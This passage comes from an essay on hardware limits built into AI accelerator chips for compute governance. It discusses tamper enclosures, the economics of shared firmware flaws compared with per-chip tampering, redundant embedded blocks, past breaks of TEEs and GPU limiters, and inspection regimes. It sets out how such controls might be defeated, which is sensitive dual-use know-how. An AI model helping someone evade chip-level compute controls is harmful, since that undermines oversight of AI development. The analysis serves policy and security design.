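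A smart card is small and uses very little power, however. An AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, runs at billions of cycles per second and often combines several pieces of silicon in one package. O'Gara and colleagues write that nobody has extensively tested the existing protections on such chips. An enclosure must let heat escape without leaving openings for tools, and its sensors must distinguish an intrusion from ordinary changes in temperature, vibration and voltage. Ma and colleagues assume that nobody can alter the hardware, so the throttles they propose would need this kind of protection if the chip's owner were the adversary.

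False alarms are a much bigger problem in a data center than on a single card. If each enclosure raised a false alarm once in 1,000 years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 100 a year, or one every three to four days. If each alarm destroyed a chip, the owner would lose 0.1 percent of the cluster each year, which may be tolerable. But a training job that uses all the chips would also have to recover from each loss. Enclosures would also make repairs harder, because technicians could no longer open the hardware freely.

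Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally accept an added cost of 1 or 2 percent, about 5 percent to satisfy a regulation, and perhaps 20 percent if leaders strongly supported the system. Whether a good enclosure would stay within these limits is unknown. Testing on real accelerators would probably require help from their designers, but O'Gara and colleagues suggest that researchers without such help could start with FPGAs, chips whose logic the user can reconfigure.

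### Paying once or paying for every chip

In a skeptical post about limits on AI chips, Rohlf (2024) argues that the cost of an attack must grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. To see why, suppose, using invented prices, that finding a shared firmware flaw costs $20 million and using it costs $10 per chip, while physical tampering costs $1 million to set up and $50,000 per chip.

| Chips freed | Cost per chip with a shared flaw | Cost per chip with physical tampering |
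|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2,000,010 | $150,000 |
| 1,000 | $20,010 | $51,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,010 | $50,100 |
| 100,000 | $210 | $50,010 |

Tampering is cheaper for someone who wants to unlock ten chips, but for 10,000, exploiting a firmware flaw they all share costs about a twenty-fifth as much as tampering. A limit can therefore withstand sophisticated laboratory attacks and still fail because of one programming mistake.

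Petrie's main adversary is a secret project with a budget of $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. That budget allows $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips. Disabling most of the blocks on those chips would take more than 50 million edits, which leaves less than $20 for each edit. If an edit took an hour, the work would take one machine about 5,700 years. If automation cut that to a minute, about 95 machines could finish in a year. Petrie's argument therefore depends on edits remaining slow and expensive, as well as on the number of blocks.

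Good organization can make simple physical work cheap. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers. They suggest pairing components electronically, so that a chip stops working when combined with parts from another device. A limit that a technician could remove with a standard replacement part would give little protection, even though the attacker would have to pay to modify every chip.

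### Ten thousand blocks and one shared flaw

With the embedded design, an attacker has to get many more things right. If the attacker has probability *p* of defeating any one block without harming the chip, and the blocks are independent, the probability of defeating all 10,000 is *p* to the power of 10,000.

| Chance of defeating one block harmlessly | Chance of defeating all 10,000 | Average number of blocks damaged |
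|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.00005 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 0.37 | 1 |
| 99.999% | 0.90 | 0.1 |

An attacker who fails at one step in 1,000 would free only about one chip in 22,000. If the attacker failed at only one step in 10,000, more than a third of the chips would survive.

The calculation assumes that a single damaged block ruins the chip, which may be too favorable to the designer, because manufacturers already sell large chips with some faulty cores switched off. At 99.9 percent, an attacker damages ten blocks on average. If the chip could work without any ten of its blocks, the attacker would succeed on about 58 percent of chips. Designers therefore need to put blocks on shared paths that the chip can't work without, not only inside cores that can be switched off.

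Redundancy also has a drawback for legitimate owners. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down during the chip's life, about 1 percent of chips would lose at least one. Designing the chip to tolerate more damage would make it more reliable, but would also let an attacker make more mistakes.

Independence is the most fragile assumption. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the block's design has a flaw that lets an attacker defeat every copy safely. The attacker's chance of success is then slightly more than 1 percent, about 220 times higher than 0.00005. Adding more blocks of the same design hardly changes this, because they would all share the flaw.

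Petrie proposes combining several block designs on each chip, some with different signature algorithms. Suppose a chip has equal numbers of three designs, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. An attacker who finds a flaw in one design still has to defeat the other 6,667 or so blocks individually. The attacker's overall chance of success falls to about 0.00009, or one in 11,000.

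Real designs are unlikely to be completely independent. The same engineers or software may introduce the same mistake into every design, and the same foundry may build all the blocks. A thief who steals the keys from one authorizer may get the keys for every design. Variety also works only if the chip needs all the designs. If one design controlled a function that owners could do without, they could ignore its blocks.

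O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying designs between chips as well, so that a flaw in one design exposes only some of the chips. This limits the damage but doesn't make any one chip harder to attack. Someone who needs 10,000 chips out of a million could still get them by exploiting a flaw in a design used on only 1 percent of the chips.

### What has happened to earlier protections

In 2021 Nvidia began to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* describes the restriction as a way to keep cards available for gaming. Within weeks of releasing the first card with the limit, Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating.

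Trusted execution environments are protected areas of a processor meant to keep data safe even from the computer's operator. In 2025, two research groups independently published physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, that defeated such protections sold by Intel and AMD. According to the forum discussion *Intel and AMD trusted enclaves, a foundation for network security*, the attacks were low-cost, and both companies say their products aren't meant to stop physical attacks. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) had warned that current versions were not secure against such attacks and required users to trust the manufacturer.

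*TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* argues that these failures reflect low demand for strong security, not a basic limit of the technology. Intel's SGX once protected against the replay of old memory contents, but Intel removed this protection because it reduced performance. The example supports the argument that better protection is possible, but it also shows that a manufacturer may give up protection for speed, and makers of AI accelerators face strong pressure to make their chips fast.

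Rohlf acknowledges that the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, has largely held up in recent years. But he expects governments to spend far more on breaking an export-control mechanism than anyone has spent on unlocking phones. By 2026, AI models had become good at finding software flaws. Manufacturers can use them to test firmware before release, but a chip owner with similar tools needs to find only one flaw that the manufacturer missed.

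### Enough protection against whom?

The CNAS report classifies settings by how much the owner will spend and how much they mind getting caught. The last column combines suggestions from the report, from Petrie and Aarne, and from Ansari.

| Setting | The owner's behavior | Protection that might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little and strongly wants to avoid discovery | Signed firmware and other existing features, properly enforced |
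| Covertly adversarial | Spends a lot but still wants to avoid discovery | Tamper evidence with inspections |
| Openly adversarial | Spends very heavily and doesn't mind discovery | A tamper response, or a prohibitive cost for every chip |

Ansari instead classifies adversaries by their resources, as commercial companies, well-funded groups outside government, and nation-states. Against the first two, a limit needs to make evasion more expensive than compliance. Against a state, Ansari would settle for evidence that inspectors can find later, because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for a state. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check whether countries are diverting nuclear material but can't physically prevent it.

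This standard suits a treaty between governments that have declared their chips and want to avoid accusations of cheating. If a country had tampered with 10,000 of a million declared chips, a random sample of about 300 would again give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding one, assuming the seals were reliable. CNAS also wants a way to track who owns each chip, since inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

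Tamper evidence is much less useful against smuggling. A smuggler has already broken the law and will not let inspectors examine the chips, so the authorities will not see a broken seal. Tamper evidence may deter a smuggler with modest resources less than it deters a rich government that wants to keep its reputation. For export controls, the limit has to keep working on chips that nobody will ever inspect.

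Petrie aims to protect fleets of 10,000 chips or more and tolerates the loss of smaller numbers, but 10,000 chips are already a substantial resource. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in 29 days, and 5,000 would take two months.

Inspections would have to be frequent for the same reason. If inspectors came once a year, an owner of 10,000 unlocked chips could complete about a dozen such training runs before anyone noticed. Ansari adds that better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability, so a number of chips that is harmless today may not stay harmless.

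### The skeptics and their critics

Rohlf believes that a limit must be "near perfect" to have lasting value, because a determined government will find any flaw and will already have the chips when it does. This argument is persuasive for firmware and other mechanisms with a single point of failure, but less so for a limit made of thousands of varied blocks, where a flaw in one block would not necessarily remove the chip's limit. Such a design could also meet Rohlf's own requirement about costs if the designers avoided shared flaws.

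A compute limit may not have to last long. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator stays in use for about three years. An attacker who took two years to find a flaw would have one year to benefit from it, and might have to start again on the next generation if the manufacturer had fixed the flaw. This argument is weaker if old chips stay useful or if successive generations reuse the same security design.

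Rohlf also argues that limits give no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has one, since buyers will choose chips without them. China's investment in its own chip industry makes this a serious objection. Older chips would also remain an alternative for several years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that 3.7 to 7.9 years would pass between a manufacturer starting work on built-in guarantees and chips with those guarantees replacing the others in frontier AI development. Rohlf's claim is probably too strong, because chips without limits may be slower, scarcer or more expensive. But once breaking a limit costs more than buying equivalent computing power elsewhere, stronger protection adds little.

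Other critics worry about the harm an effective limit could do. Ansari quotes a warning by Heim, Anderljung and Belfield that intrusive compute governance could infringe on civil liberties. Chips that owners can't unlock give great power to whoever issues the licenses, and a government could use that power against a rival company or country. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a built-in way for American agencies to listen to calls. It was never widely used, partly because of privacy concerns and its technical weaknesses.

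One reply is to require several governments to approve any change to the rules, so that none could tighten them alone. But the same arrangement could let one government block licenses that others wanted to issue, unless a majority was enough. Petrie's security goals include preventing anyone from using the blocks to stop legitimate work, but the embedded design does not specify who should decide what counts as legitimate.
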